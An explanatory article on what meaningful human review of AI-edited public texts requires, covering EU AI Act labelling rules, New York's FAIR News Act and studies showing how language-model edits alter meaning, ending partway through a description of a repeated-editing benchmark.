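# Meaningful human review in AI-assisted content pipelines

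## What human review means when AI edits a text

In publishing, human review means that a person with relevant knowledge deliberately examines a text's substance, including its facts. Newspapers, publishing houses and government offices had people review each other's work long before generative AI, software that produces text on request. Reviewers may now be checking text that a language model has edited. Within seconds, a model can rewrite an official's draft in plain language, cut a report to one paragraph or translate a page. The result tends to read smoothly whether or not it still agrees with the original, and the organisation that publishes it remains responsible for all of it.

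Such tools are in daily use. The British government's communications staff began piloting one, Assist, in November 2023, and by June 2025 it was the first generative AI tool approved for use across the UK government, according to Government Communications' *The People Factor* (2025). Since August 2026, EU law has required organisations to label AI-generated or AI-altered text on matters of public interest unless it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain.

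### From draft to update

A content pipeline is the series of steps that people and software take to move a text from draft to publication and through later updates. In small organisations, one person does several of these steps in an afternoon, but the work is much the same.

| Stage | What happens | What AI may do there |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Someone who knows the subject writes down what the text has to say | Write a first version from notes |
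| Edit | An editor improves structure, wording and tone | Correct grammar, or rewrite the whole text |
| Fact-check | A person compares the claims with their sources | Flag claims that seem to conflict with a source |
| Sign-off | An authorised person records that a particular version may go out | Nothing that counts as approval |
| Production | Staff or software fit the text to its page and add a title, a summary and translations | Write the summary, translate |
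| Publication | The text reaches readers on a website, in an app or by email | Shorten or rephrase it for each channel |
| Update | Someone changes the text because a rule, date or fact has changed | Rewrite the affected passage, and sometimes its neighbours |

These jobs differ in how far they can change a text's meaning. Grammar correction is mostly standard editing, meaning small corrections that leave meaning, style and intent alone. But even a comma can make a substantive change, one that affects what a text says, requires, permits or implies. "Pensioners who live alone may apply" restricts an offer to some pensioners, but with commas around "who live alone", every pensioner seems to qualify. Rewriting and translating involve choices of this kind in nearly every sentence. Summarising always involves them because a summary has to leave things out, and a model that drafts from notes adds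 content of its own.

The order of the review stages matters more now that AI may edit the text. The Scottish Government's *Reviewing and fact checking* puts a colleague's review before the fact-check, so that the fact-checker sees something close to the finished version. At the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website GOV.UK, staff who made a factual correction then submitted the page for a second internal review, under the *Mainstream content publishing process* as it stood in 2017. Both arrangements are based on the idea that a check applies to a particular wording. If AI rewrites a text after the fact-check, the check no longer covers the version that will be published.

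### An invented example: the heating-grant page

In an invented example of these stages, an official at a national energy agency in an EU country writes a 1,200-word web page about a grant for replacing old heating systems. The page contains 25 checkable claims: six eligibility conditions, five dates or deadlines, four amounts of money, four required documents, three exceptions and three contact details. One condition is that the applicant owns the home, but one exception lets tenants apply if their landlord agrees in writing.

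In this invented case, an AI tool rewrites the page in plain language, a colleague who knows the scheme reviews the new version, and the head of the unit signs it off. The agency's web system then uses one AI tool to write a short summary for search results and the agency's app, and another to translate the page. Both outputs go live automatically, so the head of unit has approved only one of the texts the agency publishes. A tenant who reads only the summary and sees "for homeowners" may never reach the exception.

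The Welsh Government's *Dylun*, a public record from July 2025, describes a close counterpart to the first half of that pipeline, an AI assistant for the GOV.WALES website that was then in development and not yet in use. An author with subject expertise gives Dylun a draft, and a language model simplifies and restructures it. Before publication, the author must check that the model has not wrongly changed or removed anything, and a professional content designer must then make further corrections, judge readability and approve the page.

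### Review, control, responsibility and sign-off

People use the term "human review" loosely, and this causes problems. According to *Iterating on the GOV.UK content review process* (2016), GOV.UK's content team asked its staff about content review that year. Some thought it meant training and collaboration, while others thought it meant a last check before publication. The team realised it had never formally defined the process.

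In human review, someone examines the substance of a text. Editorial control is the practical authority of an editor or equivalent to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. The person or organisation with editorial responsibility has ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, whether or not anyone there has read it. Sign-off is the recorded decision of an authorised person that the organisation may publish a particular version.

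An organisation can easily have one of these without the rest. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement, "Heat Index", that contained AI-generated misinformation, including recommendations of books that do not exist. The paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, had licensed the supplement from King Features, which is owned by the magazine publisher Hearst. Victor Lim, Chicago Public Media's marketing head, said nobody there had reviewed it and that the organisation had not historically reviewed inserts it bought, according to 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*. In a statement to the broadcaster NPR, which Connecticut Public (2025) carried, Lim said the newsroom had neither created nor approved the content, but that it was unacceptable for anything the paper gave its readers to be inaccurate.

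The paper answered to its readers for the supplement, though Lim was not making a legal admission. It could presumably have declined to print the supplement, so it had some control that it did not use. It did not review the supplement itself, and its newsroom did not sign off on it.

Even senior officials can also approve a text without checking it properly. South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy on 25 March 2026. A month later the responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). ITWeb reported that Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included "without proper verification". Catching the fictitious sources required someone to look up each reference, and the Cabinet's approval did not ensure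 that this happened.

### What "meaningful" adds

The traditional safeguard is a second reader. GOV.UK's "second pair of eyes" rule stops writers from pressing the publish button on their own work. *Talk more, queue less* (2017) justifies the rule on the grounds that someone who has spent time writing a page finds it harder to imagine reading it for the first time. This reasoning assumes that the first person knows the text well, which may not be true after an AI rewrite. The official in the invented heating-grant case knows the scheme and the original draft but may only have skimmed the new wording. The second reader would then be the first person to read it closely.

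So the presence of a second person does little to show that a review is meaningful. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (2026), a paper on the design of AI interfaces, criticizes many working systems for reducing oversight to a single review step or a nominal approval screen, where the person can see little of what the system did and has little authority to intervene. Meaningful review gives the person the information and authority that such a step lacks.

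Meaningful review depends partly on knowledge of the subject. A skilled editor who didn't know the invented heating grant would see "for homeowners" as a tidy improvement on a clumsy sentence about ownership and landlords' consent, but someone who works on the scheme would notice that it leaves out tenants.

A reviewer who knows the subject but lacks the source material will still miss some errors. The New York Times published a quotation from the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre that was actually an AI-generated summary of his views, in words he had not said. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, lists it among the year's publishing failures. Because a summary of a politician's real views sounds like the politician, a reviewer is unlikely to notice the problem without comparing the quotation with a recording or transcript. For the invented heating-grant page, the reviewer would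 need the grant regulations and the official's own draft.

Review also takes time. Checking 25 claims at one minute each takes 25 minutes, and the reviewer must still look for anything the rewrite left out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of oversight, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, also makes rubber-stamping more likely.

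A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse a text and hold up its publication. Suppose the colleague in the invented case notices the missing tenants and writes to the head of unit, but the page will go live at noon whatever the reply. The agency will then publish the error, however good the review was.

Review is wasted if the published text differs from the one the reviewer read. At England's Department for Education (DfE), a second person is supposed to check the final version in the setting where readers will see it. DfE's *Reviewing and checking content* requires staff to check accuracy again if the content has to change while they prepare that version. The Welsh Government says it built Dylun partly because senior officials were approving drafts before content designers had edited them, which often led to late changes and a need for fresh approval. Its new sequence should reduce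 this problem but doesn't remove it, because the content designer still edits after approval.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. By the mid-2010s many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began by arguing that being "in the loop" is not enough. A person can be present and affect some parts of a process without influencing the parts that matter most morally. Or the person may lack the information or the options to do anything useful, as when the job is to press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

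For their positive account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is their own. They turn these requirements into two necessary conditions for whole systems of people and machines.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that if either had been different, the outcome would have changed to match. One illustration is an image classifier that was very successful at telling wolves from huskies but failed this condition because it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

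Review can fail in this way. A reviewer who approves whatever reads fluently will approve many accurate pages, because many pages are accurate. In the invented heating-grant pipeline, the test is whether the page would still have been published if the AI had changed a deadline from March to May. If so, the review is not why the published date is correct. The pipeline can pass this test even if the AI tool doesn't understand deadlines, because under the account the human operators are part of the system, and a reviewer with the regulations open can notice a wrong date when the tool can't.

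Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The same person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap that opens when programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do.

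This gap arises in offices without any ill will. In the invented agency, the web team might know that the translation tool sometimes drops conditional clauses, and assume that the head of unit answers for content. The head of unit might accept that responsibility but believe that the tool just swaps words between languages. Naming the head of unit on a form would not close the gap because, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a manager who neither understands the system nor can change it fails the tracing condition. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the condition identifies someone to blame afterwards and also requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent the bad outcome.

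Control in this sense is compatible with bad ends, as the account's inventors say themselves. A commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon is fully in control of it, and an agency that sets out to mislead applicants could satisfy both conditions. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper on authorship, raises a different objection. Tracking seems to presuppose that the human reasons exist before the machine starts work, but people who write with generative AI often find out what they want to say as they go. This is a serious problem for an essay or an opinion column, but much less so for a grant page, because regulations fix who may apply before anyone opens the tool.

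*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) has already applied both conditions of this theory of weapons control to AI-assisted research writing, using the author's working records as the evidence for tracing. Text is easier in one respect, because a reviewer can read every word of a page before the public sees it, while no commander can inspect everything a weapon will do before it does it. That advantage is lost if the wording changes after review, as it does in the invented heating-grant pipeline once the automatic summary and translation begin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a remedy that changes the machine's surroundings rather than the machine, such as separate lanes that keep self-driving cars away from cyclists. The invented agency could similarly hold the summary and the translations until someone who knows the scheme, and can read the language, has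 compared them with the approved page.

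## Deciding which texts need review, and what the review must include

If an agency in the EU publishes its summary and translations without that comparison, it may have to tell readers that AI produced them. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has imposed this duty on deployers since 2 August 2026. Deployers are people or bodies that use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes.

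Article 50(4) applies to a text only if AI generated or manipulated it, the organisation has published it, and it informs the public on a matter of public interest. The organisation may publish such a text without a label if someone has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Otherwise it must label the text, but may still publish it. The only other exception to labelling is a narrow one for AI use that the law authorises for fighting crime, such as an automated police warning about a terrorist threat.

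The duty belongs to the organisation, not its staff. Under the European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026, a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use an AI system and for how it is used, even without technical control over it. Public authorities can be deployers. In the invented heating-grant case, the energy agency would be the deployer even if it hired a freelancer to run the tool on its behalf.

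A company that buys finished text may not count as a deployer. In the Commission's view, a company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. Neither is a platform or broadcaster that only passes on other people's AI content. An EU newspaper that licensed a supplement like the Chicago Sun-Times's "Heat Index" could argue on this basis that its supplier had the duty to label the text. The guidelines don't rule out that argument, but it might fail because a newspaper chooses what it prints.

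### Did AI generate or manipulate the text?

A page that a model drafted from notes clearly counts as AI-generated. Text that AI has edited is harder to classify, because Article 50(4) has no exception for harmless edits. The closest guidance concerns Article 50(2), which requires providers (the companies and bodies that develop AI systems and put them on the market) to build machine-readable marks into the output. Article 50(2) exempts standard editing and systems that do not substantially alter the user's input. A publisher can use the Commission's explanation of these exceptions to decide whether AI has "manipulated" a text, but the Commission wrote it for providers.

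On this account, standard editing never generates new content. The European Commission's examples of edits exempt from marking are spellchecking, grammar correction, light stylistic polishing, format conversion and the transcription of conversations. Summaries need marking, as do paraphrases and rewrites that go beyond minor correction.

The exemption for standard editing depends on how the text was changed, whatever the tool is called. Grammar correction is exempt only if it doesn't change the meaning, so a grammar checker that put commas around "who live alone" in the sentence about pensioners would not qualify, but a powerful model that fixed three typos would. This is sensible, but an organisation can't tell whether it has stayed within standard editing until someone has compared the original and edited versions.

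It is unclear whether plain-language rewriting counts as a standard edit. Under the general definition, an edit stops being standard if it materially affects the meaning, style *or* intent of the content. The example of a rewrite that needs marking, however, changes style, structure *and* meaning. A rewrite that simplified every sentence but preserved every condition would not be standard under the definition, but it might not need marking if judged by the example. An organisation that wants to be safe should assume that such a rewrite counts as manipulation.

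The guidelines also seem inconsistent about translation. They include AI translation among the edits that providers need not mark. But the Commission also says that a publisher need not label an AI-supported translation of a human-written article, on the grounds that a person has reviewed the translation. That review would be irrelevant if translation never counted as manipulation. One way to reconcile the two passages is that the provider of a translation tool need not mark its output, while the organisation that publishes the translation must review or label it. A court might disagree, but this is the prudent reading for anyone translating rules that readers will act on.

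### Is it public, and of public interest?

The European Commission considers text published if an indeterminate and fairly large number of unrelated people could read it, even behind a paywall. Private correspondence, internal staff pages and messages to a small closed group are not published. A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user also falls outside the rule.

The text must also aim to inform, by communicating knowledge, opinions or facts. Its subject must matter to society, whether locally, nationally or internationally, and merit public debate or scrutiny. The Commission's list of such subjects includes politics, public administration and services, justice, public health, environmental protection and consumer safety, plus any economic, financial, scientific or cultural development that people might reasonably debate.

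The examples of covered texts include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, a lifestyle site's AI-altered comparison of diets for a disease, a listed company's reports for investors, and a weather institute's social media post about a storm. Fantasy novels and a consultant's advice to one client are not covered. Advertisements and product descriptions are also not covered, so long as they contain no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability.

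These distinctions could exclude much of what a commercial publisher produces, but they exclude very little of a public authority's website, because "public administration and services" describes most of it. A page about who can get a heating grant would almost certainly fall within that category.

### What counts as adequate review

The European Commission expects the reviewer to apply professional judgement and subject knowledge to the substance of the text, with fact-checking as the minimum. Its models for this review are academic peer review and chains of professional validation.

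Editorial control, the alternative to human review, must cover the accuracy of the facts and the trustworthiness of the sources. The editor must also exercise it in practice, so having the power to stop a text is not enough if the editor never looked at it.

Several common practices do not count as meaningful human review. Spellchecks and grammar checks are too superficial, automated review involves no human, and cursory approval involves no real engagement with the text. Having an editorial policy is not enough either. In one of the Commission's examples of failure, an AI system writes articles, another AI system reviews and edits them, and a human editor checks only the grammar before publication, so no person has considered whether the articles are true. The other two examples are a website that posts AI-generated articles on EU policy with no deliberate review, and a self-published AI-generated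 book about climate change that no competent person has examined.

The examples that pass have a knowledgeable person, or an editor with authority, somewhere before publication:

- a newspaper article that AI altered and the editor-in-chief controlled
- an academic blog that colleagues peer-reviewed, under a research centre's responsibility
- a listed company's sustainability report that compliance staff or similar professionals reviewed
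- a public safety warning that an official approved before the civil-protection agency sent it out

The last of these gives little detail and has to be read with the fact-checking minimum, which requires the official, or someone working with the official, to have confirmed what the danger is and where. An official's approval is not enough on its own, so an approval like the South African Cabinet's would not satisfy the guidelines if nobody had checked the facts.

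The Commission describes the kind of review required but sets no minimum time, and it does not say how many facts a reviewer must check or against what. One reviewer is enough, and the definition doesn't require that person to be different from whoever ran the AI tool. GOV.UK's "second pair of eyes" rule is stricter on this point. The guidelines also define the minimum as checking the accuracy of the content, which doesn't obviously include checking for omissions. A reviewer could confirm every remaining claim on the invented grant page and still not notice that the exception for tenants was missing. An organisation that does only what the guidelines require could therefore qualify for their exception and still mislead its readers.

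Besides review or control, the exception requires someone to hold editorial responsibility, which the Commission takes to cover both the review and the publication. This can be an editor, an editorial board or a whole company. EU media law already uses the term for effective control over the selection and organisation of programmes or press publications, but under the AI Act it also applies to bodies outside the media. Most established organisations should find this requirement easier to meet than review or control, since the organisation itself can be the responsible party, though the guidelines also expect it to publish that party's contact details.

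### What the label does

An organisation that can't meet both conditions has to disclose the text's artificial origin by the time a reader first sees it. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues published in June 2026, sets out how. The label shows the letters "AI" near the headline or otherwise at the start of the text. If AI produced only part of the text, the organisation may label only that part. It can use free EU icons, including one for fully generated content and one for modified content. The European Commission does not accept a notice in terms of use that readers rarely open.

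In practice, a label is not a substitute for review. The code's drafters describe it as information about where the content came from, not about whether to trust it. In the invented case, a tenant would learn from the label that AI had written the summary, but not that tenants can apply. Article 50(4) also does not make errors in reviewed text unlawful, because the exception depends on whether adequate review took place, not on whether the reviewer caught every error. Other laws may apply to those errors.

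The invented agency might sort its texts as follows.

| Text in the invented case | How Article 50(4) probably applies | Label needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The web page, which AI rewrote and a colleague who knows the scheme reviewed | AI manipulated it, but the exception applies if the colleague checked the facts and the agency takes editorial responsibility | No |
| The AI summary that goes live automatically | The agency publishes it on a public service and nobody has reviewed it | Yes |
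| The AI translations that go live automatically | The guidelines point both ways on whether translation is manipulation | Safer to label or review |
| An AI-drafted email to one applicant | The agency has not published it | No |
| An earlier page on which AI corrected only the spelling | This is standard editing, if the meaning did not change | Probably not |

The review has to cover the summary itself, even though its source is an approved page, because the Commission's guidelines treat text that AI reformulates after sign-off as AI-generated. The guidelines are less clear in one of their favourable examples, an AI summary "of an article that has been subject to editorial control", which could mean that the editor controlled the summary or only the article.

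### A policy without a record of each review

Commitment 4 of the code sets requirements for signatories that want to rely on review instead of a label. Media service providers already subject to editorial standards and media regulation or self-regulation may keep their existing procedures. All other signatories must have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and outline the organisational measures and staff devoted to review. Bontcheva and colleagues state explicitly that signatories need not document reviews of individual texts.

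One objection is that this makes review hard to verify. The Commission's guidelines say that having an editorial policy is not enough, yet a policy is most of what Commitment 4 requires a signatory to keep on file. Suppose a regulator asked the invented agency in March whether anyone had reviewed a page from the previous October. The agency could hand over a document that named the head of unit and described the reviewing team, but it would not show whether a colleague had spent half an hour on the page or thirty seconds.

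Publishers also have a motive to claim more review than they carry out. Straight Arrow's *New York wants cigarette-style labels on AI-generated fake news* cites a Gallup survey in which more than a third of respondents said their trust in information would suffer if a news outlet disclosed that AI had helped to write an article, while only 7% said it would improve. If a label reduces readers' trust and a review policy takes only an afternoon to draft, some organisations will write the policy without doing the review and hope that nobody checks. The European Commission expects regulators assessing signatories to concentrate on whether they have implemented the code.

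The argument for the lighter rule is partly that documentation takes time. An office that publishes 300 AI-edited texts a month and spends five minutes documenting each review spends 25 hours on paperwork, which it might better spend reviewing. This would burden small publishers most. The European Commission said the code's second draft was simpler and reduced the compliance burden. The final text makes the policy proportionate to the signatory's size and resources.

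Press freedom is a more important reason. A file showing which claims a journalist checked, and with whom, could lead an official to a confidential source. Even if no source were exposed, a regulator who could routinely inspect such files would be monitoring editors' work. Commitment 4 ends with a guarantee that its implementation will not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of journalistic sources.

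But the code already gives media providers a separate route, so press freedom does little to justify the same leniency for a ministry or a manufacturer. An energy agency publishing a page about heating grants, for example, has no informants to protect. The remaining argument is cost, which is weak if the record is only a line giving the version, the reviewer and the date. The code should probably have required at least that from public authorities and large companies. Signatories may record more than the code demands, and it is in their interest to do so. Its drafters warn that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and an organisation with no record of a review will struggle to show that the review happened.

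### Legal force, penalties and enforcement

The AI Act is binding, but the European Commission's guidelines on it are not. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission calls the guidelines a first interpretation that it will revise with experience. Regulators will presumably still start from them, since the Commission wrote them to help regulators apply the Act consistently.

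The code is voluntary and adds no obligations to those in the Act. Six independent experts led the drafting and consulted more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission concluded on 8 July 2026 that the code adequately covers the relevant duties, and a board of member states' representatives endorsed that assessment the next day, according to *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morais Leitão. Deployers that do not sign the code must show by other means that they comply. The guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with the code's and explain the gaps, and warn that they may receive more requests for information.

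Breaking the transparency rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for a business, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two figures. A small publisher with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000, and a group with a turnover of €1 billion up to €30 million. When setting the fine, regulators must consider the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was intentional, and how far the offender cooperated. They may also count commitments under the code in the offender's favour.

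EU institutions, bodies and agencies can be fined up to €750,000. The guidelines give no separate figure for national authorities, and Article 99(8) of the Act lets each member state decide whether, and how far, its public bodies can be fined. The invented energy agency would have the same duty to label in any member state, but any fine for ignoring it would depend on the country.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, and the Commission's AI Office has a limited role. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, including a reader who spots an unlabelled summary that appears unreviewed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, a web page that summarises the rules, listed these enforcers in August 2026,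 when the duty was only weeks old, but reported no cases.

Publishers have no grace period. The Commission's web page about the code mentions a transition until 2 December 2026 for AI systems already on the market, but under the guidelines this covered only providers' marking duty. Organisations do not need to label texts they published before 2 August 2026, but they do need to label a text first published in September, even if AI generated it in July, unless it qualifies for the exception.

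### New York's abandoned review requirement

As State Senator Patricia Fahy introduced it in July 2025, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would have gone further than the EU. It required a human worker to review, before publication, any news content that generative AI had created in whole or in material part. The worker needed authority to approve, deny or modify that content. News organisations would also have had to label content that AI had substantially created, even after human review, whereas in the EU review excuses them from labelling. However, the bill did not require the reviewer to know the subject or check facts.

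New York legislators dropped the review requirement from the FAIR News Act before the State Senate and Assembly passed it in June 2026. The bill now requires only a conspicuous notice on news content that generative AI substantially composed, authored or created. The penalty is $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one, and a court can also order a publisher to stop violating the law. The vote was 53–7 in the Senate and 130–1 in the Assembly, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

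Human work still matters in New York's final version, which would exempt content eligible for copyright registration from the notice, because American copyright protects only human authorship. An editor who creatively rewrote an AI draft might therefore remove the need for a notice without verifying anything, while one who confirmed every fact and changed nothing probably would not. The EU's exception instead depends on whether someone checked the text.

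The objections in New York resemble those behind the EU code's concessions to the press. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) reports the argument of Gabe Rottman, of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, that a compulsory label forces news organisations to adopt the government's preferred message. Hilke Schellman, a journalism professor at New York University, told the same outlet that nobody knows where "substantial" use begins, or whether polishing grammar would count. The EU at least offers a list of examples, though it was written for providers. Diane Kennedy, who heads the New York News Publishers Association, complained to Straight Arrow that an accurate AI-written story would have to carry a label implying that it lacked credibility. Her complaint would apply less to the EU rule, which lets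 a publisher avoid the label by having someone competent check the story.

Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the news bill. In November she vetoed a different bill, which would have required AI platforms to warn users that their output may be inaccurate. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that she did so partly because the bill might conflict with free-speech protections. Even if she signs the news bill, New York will not require anyone to review AI-written news before publication.

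## Knowing what AI editing changes in a text

The most important errors in AI-edited text are changes of meaning. Reviewers need to know to look for these, because the text tends to read smoothly and they will find little by looking for clumsy writing.

### Five changes to look for

The table shows five kinds of change that can mislead people who act on a text, each illustrated with a sentence from the invented heating-grant page.

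| What changes | The official's draft (invented) | After the AI edit (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| An obligation | You must apply before work starts. | You should apply before work starts. |
| A condition or exception | You must own the home, unless you are a tenant and your landlord agrees in writing. | The grant is for homeowners. |
| A number or the scope | The grant pays up to €6,000 to replace an oil boiler. | The grant pays €6,000 to replace an old boiler. |
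| The strength of a claim | We aim to decide within eight weeks. | We will decide within eight weeks. |
| The support for a claim | A heat pump may lower your bills. | Studies show that heat pumps lower bills. |

"Must" sets a condition for getting the money, while "should" reads as advice. An applicant who hired an installer first and applied afterwards would lose the grant.

To notice that the exception for tenants is missing, the reviewer has to check the new version for each condition in the official's draft.

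The sentence about money still gives the figure of €6,000, but readers would now expect that amount, when the regulations set it as a maximum. A program that compared only the numbers in the two versions would miss this change. The edit also widens the scope from oil boilers to old boilers, so people with old gas boilers would apply in vain.

The sentence about the eight weeks is now a promise the agency never made. Edits can also weaken claims. "You will lose the grant if you miss the deadline" might become "Missing the deadline may affect your grant", which is more polite but less useful.

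An AI edit can invent support for a claim without inventing a reference. In the last row, the official made a cautious statement, and the edit credited it to studies that nobody had cited. Ellia Lebleu, a founding member of a volunteer group that removes AI-generated material from Wikipedia, says that invented references are now much rarer because models can retrieve real sources. But citations that do not support the text are "extremely commonplace", Lebleu says in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*. A reviewer who only confirms that a source exists will miss these.

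### What three models did to 86 essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) studied changes of this kind in essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars in an essay suitable for a local newspaper, then revised the draft after an expert commented on it. The essays therefore show how people revise their own writing without AI.

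The researchers gave three models (gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) the same first drafts and expert comments. They used five kinds of instruction: to revise generally, to make minimal edits, to correct the grammar, to complete an essay from its first paragraph, and to expand its ideas. They then compared the models' versions with the students' own second drafts.

The students' revisions were mostly small and went in different directions. The models changed the essays more and tended to push them all towards support for self-driving cars. Of the three models, gpt-5-mini caused the largest shifts and Claude Haiku the smallest. Essays shifted most when the models completed or expanded them, unsurprisingly, since both tasks call for new content. It is more worrying that the essays' meaning also shifted when the researchers asked only for grammar edits.

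One student doubted that America was ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to edit for grammar, wrote "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edit reversed the comparison, so the reason no longer supports the sentence's conclusion, which is still that America is not ready. It also removed the student's "perhaps".

Other essays in the study contain subtler changes. One student wrote that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help", and a grammar edit by gpt-5-mini weakened the claim by adding "likely" and "in the near term". Another student wrote that 81% of crashes are due to human error, and the model's general revision introduced the figure with "studies estimate". That revision also attributed a real accident partly to impaired judgement, though the student had given no cause.

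Some of the changes were arguably improvements. The same student assumed that self-driving cars would be electric, and the grammar edit changed this to "if self-driving cars are electric". The new wording is more careful, but it changes the claim, so a person should decide whether to accept it. On a grant page, adding a sensible-looking condition that isn't in the regulations could turn away people who qualify.

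### How the researchers measured meaning

Abdulhai and colleagues relied mainly on sentence embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The researchers treated each list as the coordinates of a point and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revised version. The arrow shows how far the content moved and in which direction. To plot the arrows, they reduced the coordinates to two dimensions, the ones along which the essays varied most. They repeated the analysis with a second embedding model and found the same pattern.

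Embeddings are good at detecting broad drift across a large set of essays, but they are a poor test of whether a single page is still correct. Changing "must" to "should" in a 1,200-word page would barely move its embedding, though the change could lead an applicant to lose the grant. A faithful plain-language version might move the embedding much further simply because it uses different words. The size of the shift therefore doesn't prove whether the page's claims have changed.

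This is why the quoted examples are as important as the arrows. The researchers say that models frequently changed an essay's conclusion, even in grammar and minimal edits, but they give examples rather than a count. The study therefore doesn't show how often a grammar edit reverses or weakens a claim.

The wording of the prompts also affects how to interpret the results. The instruction for a "minimal" edit was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which most editors would consider more than minimal. The models replaced much of the vocabulary. On the study's measure of word differences between drafts, the students' revisions centred on 0.2 to 0.3, while the "minimal" edits averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 when the models had the expert's comments.

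The grammar prompt ("Revise this essay for grammar") was much narrower. Without the expert's comments, grammar edits produced a shift roughly five to nine times smaller than "minimal" edits did: 0.051 against 0.240 for gpt-5-mini, and 0.039 against 0.347 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Some of the new arguments in the "grammar" edits probably came from the model acting on the expert's comments. Those comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request to fix the grammar. On the second embedding model's scale, gpt-5-mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.042 with the comments and by 0.013 without them. An office that gives an AI tool a colleague's comments and asks for a light edit could run into the same problem.

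All three models were smaller and cheaper than their makers' best at the time, and newer models may follow a grammar instruction more closely. The study still gives good reason to doubt that asking for a harmless edit is enough to get one.

### Writers who let the model do the work

In a separate trial, Abdulhai and colleagues paid 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to gpt-4o-mini to use however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 had the model write less than 40% of their text, and the researchers counted the other 27 as heavy users.

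Another model classified the essays, and by its classification the share that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so if, for example, 30 in 100 essays were neutral without AI, about 51 would be neutral with heavy use. Light users, who mostly asked for information or advice, wrote essays much like those of people without AI.

A weakness of the comparison is that participants chose how heavily to use the model. People with no firm opinion about money may have been the most willing to let it write for them. If so, some of the neutrality came from the participants rather than the model.

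The heavy users' own ratings call for the same caution but are more useful to publishers. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who had written without AI. An author's satisfaction with an AI version is therefore weak evidence that it still expresses what the author meant. If the official in the invented case tells the head of unit that the new page "reads well", the head of unit learns little about the 25 claims on it.

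### Damage over repeated edits

Organisations also edit the same text many times. DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that researchers at Microsoft published in April 2026, tests what happens when an AI system edits a document repeatedly with almost no human checking. It covers 310 work environments, each with a starting document and a set of editing tasks, in 52 professional fields, including coding, crystallography, recipes and music notation. The researchers tested 19 models on it.

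Checking thousands of edits by hand would have been slow, so the researchers used round trips. They give a model an instruction that transforms the document, then start a fresh session and give it the opposite instruction. For example, the model might reorder the sections and record the old order in a separate file, then be asked to put them back. A perfect model would return the original document. Software written for each field scores how closely the result matches the original, with 100 for a perfect match. Each round trip counts as two interactions, and the main test chains ten round trips together.

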